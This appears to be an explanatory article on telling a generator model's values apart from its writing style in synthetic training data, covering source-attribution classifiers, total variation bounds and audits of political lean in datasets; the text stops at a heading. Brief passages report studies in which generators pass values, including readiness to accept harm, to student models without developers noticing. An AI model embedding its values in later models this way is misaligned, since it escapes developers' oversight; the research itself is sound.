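# Telling a generator's values from its writing style in synthetic training data

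## Values, stances and style in generated text

Synthetic training data is text written by one language model, the generator, and used to train another, the student. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Developers use synthetic data because a generator can produce many thousands of example answers quickly and cheaply.

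Generated text carries traces of the model that wrote it. Some are stylistic habits, such as frequent use of bullet points or opening with a compliment. Others are positions on what is good, fair or permitted, which perhaps nobody asked for. A student model can learn both from the same words, so telling them apart takes some care.

### How generated text reaches a student

A developer can generate a dataset while giving the generator very little instruction. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a study of how training changes the positions that models take, describes this process for Alpaca, a popular dataset from 2023. Alpaca's makers showed an OpenAI model 175 instructions and answers written by people. The model then wrote new instructions and answered them itself, for a total of roughly 52,000. Alpaca's makers gave it no document describing which values its answers should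 show.

Other developers start from a written specification, such as a constitution or a model spec, that states the values the data should show. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude uses it to write conversations, write answers that fit the constitution, and rank possible answers, all of which can be used to train later Claude models. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), developers usually split a single document into separate values and generate many varied texts that each reinforce a few of them.

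*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for making one such dataset, in which users want advice about an ethically awkward problem. The researchers divide the constitution into sections and generate scenarios, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude drafts the user's message, then reviews and improves it. A model then writes a first answer under an added instruction to follow the constitution, and Claude rewrites that answer with the relevant section included in the prompt. Without this final rewrite, the student misbehaved in 19% of test dilemmas instead of about 1%. The generator therefore supplies the scenario, the question, the answer and the revision, and no constitution is detailed enough to settle every choice it makes in doing so.

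Training on the finished text takes two common forms. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability π(y | x) that the student gives to each answer y after its prompt x, by minimizing the average of −log π(y | x) over the dataset. Every word of the answer counts towards that average, whether it is part of a greeting or an opinion. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so what the student can learn from a pair depends on how the two answers differ.

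### What the terms mean

A value is a normative consideration (one about what ought to be) that shapes how a text answers a question of judgement. This definition follows Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), who catalogued the values in 308,210 conversations between people and Claude in *Values in the Wild*. They judged values from the answers alone and made no claim about what goes on inside the model. This approach suits the study of datasets, where only the text is available.

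A stance is narrower than a value. It is the position a text takes on a specific issue, which can be support, neutral or oppose. Bhatia and colleagues give "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" as an example of a question that elicits a stance. A question about the current immigration rate does not call for one, because it has a factual answer.

A text can express values without taking a stance. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user complains that their job does not match the role they expected. An answer that suggests reshaping the role expresses personal agency, and one that suggests using the time to build new skills expresses professional growth. Neither answer takes a position on an issue that a pollster would ask about.

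Style covers habits of wording, layout, length and tone that could change while the text's positions stay the same.

Value leakage is value-laden content that comes from the generator and was not requested in the prompts or the specification. Nobody can identify it from the text alone, because it depends on what the developer requested. Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with two answers from the same generator, which they had told to support a given value in one answer and oppose it in the other. The strong opinions in this data are not leakage, because the researchers asked for them. Yoo and Shin found what looks like leakage in *Fair or Framed?*, which analysed 10,850 news articles by seven models. The articles leaned left, and neutral ones were rare even when the models had a balanced set of opinions to work from.

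What a dataset expresses can come from the request, the generator's values or the generator's style. AI models sometimes help shape the request. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a constitution for training data that its team wrote with several AI agents, taking close inspiration from Claude's constitution. Anthropic asked earlier Claude models for feedback on the latter. A model's values can enter a specification this way, and the definition of leakage would then count them as requested.

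### One question, four answers

Suppose a developer wants sample answers to the question "Should the country issue more work visas next year?" Here are four that a generator might write.

| | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| **Terse** | Yes. Farms and care homes cannot fill their jobs, and new workers pay tax from their first month. | No. Rents are already too high for people who live here, and cheap labour from abroad holds wages down. |
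| **Chatty** | Great question! There are two things to think about. Staffing: farms and care homes can't fill their jobs. Tax: new workers pay in from month one! So yes, more visas would be a good move. | Great question! There are two things to think about. Housing: rents are already too high for people who live here. Pay: cheap labour from abroad holds wages down! So no, more visas would be a bad move. |

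Answers in the same column give the same stance and reasons in different styles, while those in the same row share a style but differ in stance and reasons. A program that guesses which model wrote an answer might succeed just by distinguishing terse answers from chatty ones, in which case its success would not show which model favours more visas.

The columns differ in their reasons as well as their stance. The answers in favour of the visas appeal to staffing and public money, while those against appeal to rents and wages. A fifth answer could support the visas on the ground that people born in poor countries deserve a fair chance. It would share the left-hand column's stance but reflect a different value, and a label that records only support or opposition would not distinguish it from the other answers in favour.

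None of the four is evidence of leakage on its own. If the developer asked for the case in favour, the left-hand column is what they requested. If they asked only for an answer, and nine hundred out of a thousand were in favour, the dataset is skewed towards a position that nobody chose.

In real data, some paired answers differ mainly in stance and others mainly in style. Bhatia and colleagues generated deliberately opposed answers to a question about the main debates over reproductive rights. The two replies open with almost the same sentence, then one supports abortion rights and the other focuses on the case against them. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used preference datasets, the same researchers found that the chosen and rejected answers differ mostly in length, tone and writing style, and hardly at all in stance.

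### A working test, and the cases that resist it

A feature of a text is style if it could change while every position in the text stays the same. Exclamation marks, headings and phrases like "Great question!" are clearly style by this test, but a yes or no answer about visas is not.

Some published lists of values mix values with style. The labels that Huang and colleagues found most often include "clarity", in 16.6% of conversations, and "thoroughness", in 14.3%. Both fit their definition of a value, since an answer can be clear because clarity seemed to matter. But a writer could make a clear answer confusing, or cut a thorough one to half its length, without changing its positions, so much of what these two labels cover is style by the working test.

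Hedging is harder to separate from stance. A terse "yes" is still a yes with "this is a complex issue" added, but as more qualifications are added the answer eventually becomes neutral, though no single phrase makes it so. Cautious wording can also accompany a definite stance. When Bhatia and colleagues told their generator to oppose action on climate change, one answer called for "balanced approaches" while warning of job losses and higher living costs. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political neutrality is not well defined, and that "bias", in the sense of a departure from it, therefore cannot be either. An even-handed answer treats a question as open, which is itself a position to someone who thinks the question is settled.

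A refusal may contain no position to hold constant. Stance classifiers tend to label both refusals and balanced answers "neutral", though the two have little in common. Of 500 neutral examples that Bhatia and colleagues examined from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A refusal could be read as a habit of style or as a position on what a model may properly discuss, and frequent refusals can change scores on many values at once. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) partly supports the second reading, since it counts declining a political question without good reason as a form of bias. Comparing responses across prompts can reveal a bias that no single refusal shows, as when a generator refuses to argue for more visas but readily argues for fewer.

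Agreement with the user also has to be judged across many texts. OpenAI wrote a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five political slants each. The neutral question about the US border is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the most charged versions refer to racist militarization or to invasion. A generator that agrees with all five versions will produce texts with clear but contradictory stances. Its deference stays constant across them, and might be a value or mere politeness. Deference is also selective, since Huang and colleagues found that Claude often mirrored appeals to authenticity but countered deception with honesty. A slanted question supplies an opinion without requesting agreement, so it seems fairer to attribute the agreement to the generator than to the prompt.

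OpenAI tries to separate tone from substance by allowing a model to mirror the user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral. This is close to the working test, but the distinction sometimes fails. The same OpenAI document counts language that amplifies the user's slant as bias, along with scare quotes around the user's words. Although scare quotes are only punctuation, they can dismiss a point of view without any argument.

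Values are probably hardest to separate from style in the choice of which considerations to mention. Suppose one answer on visas discusses rents and wages, another discusses staffing and tax, and both are accurate and make no recommendation. On a strict reading, the two answers don't differ in position, because neither takes a stance. Under the definition of a value given above, they do differ, because different considerations shape them. The second reading is better for this purpose, since a student model that learns to mention rents whenever immigration comes up has learned something about what matters. But a short answer has to leave most things out, so one omission is weak evidence. A good case for leakage requires a lean in the same direction across many answers, where the prompts did not call for it.

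The test is also limited because it sorts features of a text, and a feature that is plainly style may still affect what a student does. Tang and Yen (2026) found in *Imprinting* that ordinary words and formatting in correct answers to academic questions could pass to students their generator's readiness to accept harm.

### Why developers care about the difference

A developer can live with a student model that has inherited a chatty manner, which may annoy readers but is visible. An inherited opinion about immigration is more serious, because the developer may never have known it was there and the student will repeat it to people who take it for a considered answer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) raises the possibility that models that write training data could embed their values in later models without the developers realizing.

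Such a lean in the training data can grow in the models trained on it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers, controlling the share that came from each of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. On questions that the training data covered, the models' direct answers leaned further towards the group with the larger share than the data did. The effect was smaller when the models reasoned before answering. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of opinions brought even very lopsided models back to balance, but direct preference optimization, a common way of training on preference pairs, left them close to where they had started when the mix was even.

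Liu and colleagues also used some of these models as generators, and the students picked up the generators' preferences from task data that contained no explicit opinion questions. Deleting every question about immigration from a dataset may therefore not stop a student from learning the generator's view of immigration.

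## What a classifier that names the generator measures

A developer who suspects that a generator has left its opinions in a dataset might first check whether it has left any trace. Source attribution, the task of predicting which model wrote a text, is a quick way to check, and it works very well. But a classifier can recognize a generator in almost every answer without detecting its values, because it can use any difference between two bodies of text, and a difference in values is only one of many.

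### How source attribution works

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known version of the experiment in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They gave the same prompts to several models and labelled each answer with the name of the model that wrote it. They then trained a classifier on most of the answers and tested it on the rest. The models need the same prompts because if one had answered mainly cookery questions, the classifier could identify it from words like "flour".

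The main test used five chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each and kept 1,000 of those for testing. Their classifier was a language model adapted to turn a text into a list of numbers, with a final layer that uses those numbers to pick one of the five models. It picked the right model for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. With only two models to choose between, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

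The result holds for other classifiers, generators and prompts. BERT, a much older text model, reached 91.1% on the same task. The classifier scored 96.3% at telling apart four small open models, where guessing would get 25%. Accuracy fell only to 93.0% when the prompts asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type. Classifiers trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another scored between 88% and 99%.

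Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. Given four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It could barely distinguish answers that one model wrote under different sampling settings, which control how the model picks each next word. Its accuracy on the easiest pair of settings was 59.6%, against 50% for guessing.

### Which features give a model away

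Sun and colleagues altered the answers in various ways and retrained the classifier on each version to find out what it was using.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy on the five chat models |
|---|---|
| The full answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or other special characters | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Only the layout (headings, lists, bold type and so on) | 73.1% |
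| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

The classifier could name the model from an answer's shuffled words nearly nine times out of ten. A shuffled answer about work visas would still contain "visas", "rents" and "not", but a reader may no longer be able to tell which side it was on. Even very common words helped, since Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other models did.

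A far simpler classifier, which uses only how often words and pairs of words occur, reached 85.5% accuracy. The phrases it associated most strongly with ChatGPT included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while those for Claude included "according to" and "based on". Most of these phrases start a sentence or link it to the next. The first word or part of a word in an answer was enough for around 50% accuracy.

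For the layout test, the researchers replaced all ordinary text with "xxx" and kept only the formatting. This removed any opinion about immigration, but the classifier still identified the generator correctly for 73.1% of the answers.

### Results for newer models

Developers no longer generate much data with the models of 2024, but Sun and colleagues' method also works on newer ones. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) applied it to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models from Mistral and Meta. All five wrote 90 to 220 words of continuous prose, without headings or lists. Accuracy was 99.56%, so the method does not need layout to succeed.

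The classifier was more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text than on new model releases. After training on news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews, it scored 95.04% on patents and forum questions written under a different system prompt. Its accuracy fell to 71.98% on later versions of the same five model families, and to 65.27% when the kind of text changed as well. The patterns it had learned for GPT-5 therefore applied only partly to the models that followed it.

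The task also makes a large difference. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a combination of features to distinguish eight model families, and were right 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. In a separate test on 200 prompts of five types, accuracy was 95% for arguments and advice, 88% for creative writing and 85% for explanations, but only 39% for combining given sources and 36% for rewriting a given text. This is probably because the first three types leave a model free to choose its own content and structure. The models' opinions are a less likely explanation, since accuracy was high even for creative writing and explanations. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of such methods, also warns that attribution is sensitive to the prompt and the generation settings.

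By November 2026, identifying the generator no longer required training a classifier. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked leading models which model had written a story, news article or op-ed, without listing candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.2 for 99.8%. On texts from eight other labs, these figures fell to 20% and 35%.

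### The best possible score

All these scores measure the same underlying quantity. Suppose that two generators, A and B, each wrote half of a collection of texts. Let P(x) be the probability that A writes the text x, and Q(x) the probability that B writes it. A classifier can do no better than to name, for each text, whichever generator was more likely to write it. Its accuracy is then

½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)) = (1 + TV) / 2,

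where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, defined as ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. The two sides of the equation are equal because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. TV is 0 if the generators produce every text equally often, in which case the best classifier can only guess, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

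The formula adds up gaps in probability whatever their cause, so a gap from a favourite opening word counts as much as an equal gap from a political conviction. Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell ChatGPT from Claude 99.3% of the time, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.986, close to the maximum of 1. Two models could be this far apart and still agree about everything.

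Suppose two generators take the same positions on every issue, but generator A opens 95% of its answers with "Certainly" and generator B opens 2% of its answers that way. A classifier that names A when an answer opens with "Certainly", and B otherwise, will be right for 95% of A's answers and 98% of B's. On equal numbers of answers from each, its overall accuracy is 96.5%, even though the generators' values don't differ.

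Now suppose that A and B write in the same style but differ on one policy, which A supports in 50% of its answers and B in 60%. Supporting answers from A and B are indistinguishable, and so are opposing answers. TV is then 0.1, and no classifier can name the right generator more than 55% of the time. A developer who saw that score could easily conclude that the two generators were interchangeable.

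Counting the positions would quickly correct that impression. With 1,000 texts from each generator, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022.

The expected difference of 0.10 is about 4.5 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. A source classifier has to judge each text on its own, and a single supporting answer is only weak evidence about who wrote it. A count pools the evidence from all 2,000 texts. (It does assume that somebody can label each text's stance correctly, which is a problem of its own.)

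Suppose the generators differ in both their openings and their positions, and each generator's choice of opening is independent of the position it takes. The best possible accuracy is then as follows.

| Answers that open with "Certainly" (A / B) | Answers that support the policy (A / B) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% / 2% | 50% / 50% | 96.5% |
| Same share for both | 50% / 60% | 55% |
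| 95% / 2% | 50% / 60% | 96.5% |
| 95% / 2% | 10% / 90% | 96.5% |

Even when A supports the policy in 10% of its answers and B in 90%, an answer that begins with "Certainly" is more likely to come from A, whichever side it takes. The best classifier can therefore use the opening word and ignore the policy, so its accuracy is the same whether the generators agree completely or hardly at all.

Most datasets cover many topics, which hides disagreements further. If one prompt in a hundred concerns immigration, and A and B differ only in that A always favours more of it and B always favours less, their total variation distance is 0.01. The best classifier would be right 50.5% of the time. A student trained on either dataset would still see only one side of the issue.

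High accuracy is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for value leakage. Attribution between generators would also miss the leakage of any unrequested lean that the generators share. To the extent that the seven models in Yoo and Shin's study share a leftward lean, for example, that lean wouldn't help a classifier tell them apart.

### Similar arguments from recognizable models

Real models resemble the "Certainly" example more than one might expect. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave models from five labs 195 questions from *New York Times* debates and compared their essays with the original human replies. Only 3.4% of the models' main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% of the human writers'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for basic hygiene without the neurotic pursuit of sterility.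 The models also gave similar reasons, since among essays with the same main argument, 9.1% of their supporting points were unique, compared with 41.0% of the human writers'.

Desai and colleagues' detectors identified models from three of those five labs almost perfectly, in a test that included op-eds. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models can be easy to tell apart even when their arguments are much the same.

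A classifier trained on political texts may not rely on their politics either. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had models from four commercial families analyse the same 55 political statements under a single prompt. A small classifier identified the source with an F1 score of 0.991 (1 is perfect), and 0.978 on analyses of 24 new statements. One of the four models, GPT-5.2, often wrote "not verifiable as stated". A classifier that learned to associate this phrase with GPT-5.2 would do well on its texts without learning anything about its politics.

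### Signals that survive rewriting

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the models' answers, translate them into Chinese, or summarize them in one paragraph. Classifiers could still recognize the generator, so the signal can hardly consist of words like "Certainly". Even on the summaries, accuracy was 58.1%, nearly three times chance. Sun and colleagues concluded that part of what distinguishes the models is the meaning of their answers. If so, the models may also differ in their values.

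Paraphrasing leaves more style in place than the reply assumes. Modarres and colleagues tested several groups of features separately. Using only length, layout, punctuation and repetition, their classifier identified the right family for 52.4% of the original answers and 48.1% of the fully paraphrased ones, so the paraphraser had evidently preserved much of this style.

The accuracy of their combined classifier fell from 81.4% to 71.9% after paraphrasing, and to 55.9% when the researchers also removed the formatting, punctuation, capital letters and the words at the start and end of each answer. So much of the signal that survived paraphrasing was still surface form. The same study measured semantic content with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to capture meaning. Removing the surface features without paraphrasing lowered the embeddings' accuracy from 66.0% to 50.9%, so they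 had also been picking up some style.

But 55.9% is still far above the 12.5% expected from guessing, and some of the remaining signal probably lies in the content. The more important problem is that content can differ without values differing. When Sun and colleagues asked a language model to describe how the answers differed, it described ChatGPT's as detailed, with plenty of background, and Claude's as concise and limited to the essential points. Suppose two models explain how a heat pump works. One includes the history of refrigeration and some efficiency figures, while the other spends three sentences on the refrigerant. Their answers would still differ after translation into any language, and might well differ after being summarized, but the difference wouldn't show what either model considers good or fair.

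Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's prose from its ideas, which they define as everything an author decides to say, including claims, events and how the text is organized. Under this definition, a model's tendency to end stories where they began counts as a recognizable idea about storytelling, but not necessarily a moral or political one.

The reply is right about some cases. A habit of mentioning rents whenever immigration comes up reflects a value, and it would still be there after the text was translated. Some of the cues that Desai and colleagues' detectors cited for their answers also come close to values. The detectors described Claude's news articles as balanced and non-partisan, and its op-eds as charitable to the other side. They also noted that GPT hedges its claims and that Gemini invents sources and quotations.

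Besides these cues, the detectors also listed the spaces around Claude's dashes and the missing comma before "and" in GPT's lists. A model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer, so the list doesn't show how much each cue contributed. Neither does the accuracy figure, which could be just as high if the detectors had used punctuation alone.

### Captions, and the images made from them

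Image captions are a useful test because a model can choose what to mention but has little occasion to take sides. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), Tao, Shi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o describe 10,000 pictures, each at three levels of detail. Most came from standard collections of photographs and other web images, and 1,000 were handwritten digits, which leave little room for opinion. A classifier correctly identified which model wrote a caption more than 99% of the time, where guessing would get 33.3%.

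The classifier still identified the generator with 95.6% to 97.9% accuracy after paraphrasing, depending on the paraphrasing model and its instructions, and with 92.9% accuracy when Tao and colleagues reduced each caption to its keywords. Their analysis suggests that it could still rely on differences in what the captions described. Gemini's captions were the most detailed of the three in 84% of comparisons, and contained an average of 5.2 basic colour words, against 2.1 for GPT-4o. Gemini also tended to mention the camera angle, while Claude focused on the lighting. These are all choices about content, so they count as semantic by the standards of the reply, but it would be a stretch to call them values.

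Tao and colleagues then gave the captions to image generators and trained another classifier to identify, from each image, which model had written its caption. With the best image generator, FLUX.1-schnell, the classifier was right 49.85% of the time, above the 33.3% expected from guessing but far below the result for text. The same kind of network had reached 76.7% in telling apart collections of natural images, so it could do better when the images differed more. People showed a similar pattern, correctly identifying which model wrote the caption 78% of the time from the text but only 42% of the time from the image.

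The loss seems to occur while the image generator is producing the picture. The components that process its prompt still carried enough information to identify which model wrote the caption at least 94% of the time. In the pictures, a high-angle view specified in the caption could become an eye-level one, and different words for a colour often produced nearly the same shade. The large differences in detail between the captions mostly disappeared, and GPT-4o's sparse descriptions led to slightly more detailed pictures than the others.

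So a trace can be obvious in a text and have little effect on what another system makes from it. But Tao and colleagues used the captions as prompts and did not train an image generator on them. The small effect of camera angles on an image generator also does not show that a political lean would have as small an effect on a language model.

### What students inherit

Language models trained on generated text keep much more of its fingerprint. Sun and colleagues had two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, answer the same prompts, then trained two copies of Qwen2.5, one on each set of answers. A classifier could tell the two copies' writing apart with 98.9% accuracy.

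Training identical models on text from different generators had made them easy to distinguish. The researchers also tried the reverse, training the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

Both results show that a generator's habits can pass to its students, but Sun and colleagues did not measure whether any values passed too. A classifier might recognize a student that had copied only its generator's headings and opening phrases. The score of 59.8% also does not show that the two students trained on ChatGPT's conversations had come to agree. Even if no classifier could score higher, the total variation distance between their texts would be about 0.2. Their support for a policy could then differ by nearly 20 percentage points, or by more if only some of their texts discuss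 it.

Later work by Ko and colleagues traced students back to their generators with a method called ATLAS, which learns how each model family writes and then checks which family makes a given text most probable. For each of six students whose generators were publicly known, ATLAS attributed the largest share of the student's texts, between 63.3% and 93.6%, to the right family.

Such results depend on which names a classifier can choose from. In another test, ATLAS could choose only GPT, Claude or Gemini, and it attributed 85.2% of texts by Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to Claude. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 could name any lab, and it correctly named Moonshot for 77% of texts by the same model. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the options, their classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

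By contrast, the three best detectors in Desai and colleagues' study attributed at least 89% of the texts from the next Moonshot model, Kimi K3, to Claude, even though they could have given any answer. This fits Anthropic's report that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's outputs. All three detectors identified the same dry wit in Kimi K3's writing as in Claude's, and one also identified the same spaced dashes. Finding out whether Kimi K3 shares Claude's views on immigration would require asking both models about the subject and comparing the positions they take.

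## Measuring the values and stances in a dataset

To compare the positions in two datasets, researchers need a label for each text, but large datasets contain too many texts to label by hand. Researchers therefore hand-label a small sample, check how closely a classifier reproduces their labels, and run the classifier on the rest. This gives a value profile, which is the share of texts that express each value or take each side of an issue. A profile can reveal a lean that source attribution would miss, but it does not show where the lean came from.

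### From documents to a value profile

Measurement begins with a list of values or issues, each defined so that two people would apply it in the same way. "Stricter limits on immigration" is a better entry than "immigration" because it names a policy that a text can support or oppose, not just a topic. The resulting profile will not show a lean on any issue missing from the list.

Most texts in a general dataset are unrelated to any given issue. If 1% of answers discuss immigration, a random sample of 2,000 contains only about 20 that do. Researchers can search a much larger sample with a fast filter, such as a keyword list, and send only the matches to a slower, more accurate classifier. But the filter can bias the result. A search for "immigration" would miss an answer that recommends more visas for farm workers without using that word.

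At least two people then label some of the texts independently, to find out whether the question has answers that people can agree on. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of texts on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. The adjustment matters because most texts are neutral on most issues. Two people who each picked "neutral" for a random 85% of texts, and "support" for the rest, would agree on 74.5% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only about 0.61.

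Comparing the classifier's labels with the human labels gives its precision and recall. For the label "support", precision is the share of texts with that label that do support the policy, and recall is the share of supporting texts that the classifier finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 averages it over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

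The last step is to turn the labels into shares with confidence intervals. A common method, the bootstrap, draws thousands of new samples from the labelled texts, with replacement, computes the share in each, and uses the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval. If a generator answered each prompt ten times, the ten answers will resemble one another, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Resampling whole prompts with all their answers avoids this.

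### Political leanings in six datasets

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) followed these steps for six datasets used to train three families of open models: OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. The figures here come from the paper's 2026 revision. Four datasets are for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. The other two are for later stages of OLMo 3's training, one for supervised fine-tuning and one for preference training.

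The researchers excluded code, mathematics, and documents that were not in English. They used all of the preference data, but sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the largest dataset, and 200,000 from each of the others. To draw a sample, they read through a dataset once and kept the first N documents. Each later document, the i-th in the dataset, then replaced a random document in the sample with probability N/i, which gave every document the same chance of being selected.

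Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If one label was neutral and the other was not, the ensemble used the non-neutral label. If one was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, it used Gemma's. On 2,923 news articles with human labels, the ensemble had a macro F1 of 0.73. It found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. The gap was smaller on 145 documents from Dolma, where it found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones.

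| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pre-training, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training, Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
| The Pile | Pre-training, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
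| Dolci fine-tuning mix | Supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 (5.75–6.90) |
| Dolci preference mix | Preference training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 (4.17–4.80) |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the ratio is by far the highest in the two datasets used after pre-training. Those two contain a smaller share of left-leaning documents than any pre-training dataset. Their ratios are higher because the share of right-leaning documents drops by an even larger factor.

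The intervals account only for sampling error and leave out classifier errors, which could be much larger. Since the ensemble misses more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, Ceron and colleagues note that the true share of left-leaning text may be higher than they report.

They also looked up the news outlets that some documents came from. In the three pre-training datasets that record web addresses, between 79.9% and 85.9% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. This supports the direction of the skew, but the check is not fully independent. The list of outlets contains 74 on the left and only 20 on the right, and the researchers counted only documents that their classifier had already labelled left or right.

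### Stances on eight policies

A single left-right label does not show which policies a dataset favours. Ceron and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 mini label documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on eight policies, such as restrictive migration and expanded social welfare. Two people annotated 200 documents from Dolma to test the labels. Their kappa averaged 0.655 and ranged from 0.48 for restrictive financial policy (budget cuts and lower debt) to 0.89 for environmental protection. The classifier's macro F1 was 0.81.

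The more experienced annotator settled any disagreements, so on financial policy the "correct" labels depend heavily on one person's judgement. A classifier that matched those labels perfectly would still disagree quite often with the other annotator.

The stance of a dataset on a policy is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. It runs from −1, if every document that takes a side is opposed, to 1, if they are all in favour. A slip in the paper's text describes S as the number of opposing documents, but the reported agreement between datasets and models makes sense only if S counts support. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a stance of 0.59. Restrictive migration had 234 in favour and 280 against, for a stance of −0.09.

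The formula leaves out neutral documents, so a strong stance can rest on few texts. A sample of nearly 200,000 documents from the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2, an earlier model, had 17 in favour of restrictive migration and 87 against. This gives a stance of −0.67, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.82 to −0.53. The score also does not measure how much text about migration a student would be trained on, which might matter as much as the side the texts take.

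Ceron and colleagues then compared the datasets with the models trained on them. They used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, such as one in favour of free childcare. Each model responded to every statement 2,160 times, with varied wording and instructions. Across the eight policies, the correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88. It was 0.96 for OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.66 for Pythia, whose result was not statistically significant.

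These correlations are high, but each is based on only eight data points. They also ignore the overall level of support, so a model could favour every policy much more than its data does and still have a correlation of 1. The four pre-training datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon2's stances would probably match The Pile, which it was not trained on, almost as well as they match RefinedWeb. The researchers describe the link as an association and do not claim that the data caused the models' stances. Testing whether it did requires training models on data that differ in a known way, as Bhatia and colleagues did.

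### Why a skew does not identify its source

A leftward lean in a dataset could come from a generator, but prompts, topics and human writing can also produce one. The pre-training datasets are largely web text and already lean left. Developers also choose which documents to keep and which questions to include.

The choice of topics alone can change the ratio. Suppose that a generator's answers about discrimination lean left 90% of the time and right 2% of the time, while its answers about tax lean left 20% of the time and right 20% of the time. With 500 prompts on each topic, it will write 550 left-leaning answers and 110 right-leaning ones, a ratio of 5. With 100 prompts about discrimination and 900 about tax, the same generator, with the same leanings on each topic, will write 270 left-leaning answers and 182 right-leaning ones, a ratio of about 1.5.

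Something similar may be happening in the fine-tuning mix. When Ceron and colleagues grouped the politically leaning documents by topic, one of the most common groups in this mix had keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect". That group was not among the 20 most common in Dolma 3. The keywords suggest answers in which a chatbot declines to repeat a stereotype. If developers added prompts for such answers to teach a model to avoid insulting minorities, they asked for much of the resulting support for minority rights, so it would not be leakage.

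The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 fits this explanation. In that data, 1,509 documents took a side on "liberal society", which covers civil rights and protections for minorities, and all but 43 were in favour. That is more than for the other seven policies combined. To find out what the generator added, a developer would need to compare answers to the same prompts, topic by topic.

The ratio of 4.46 for the preference mix is also limited because it does not separate chosen answers from rejected ones, and students learn from the difference between the two.

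### An audit of values in preference data

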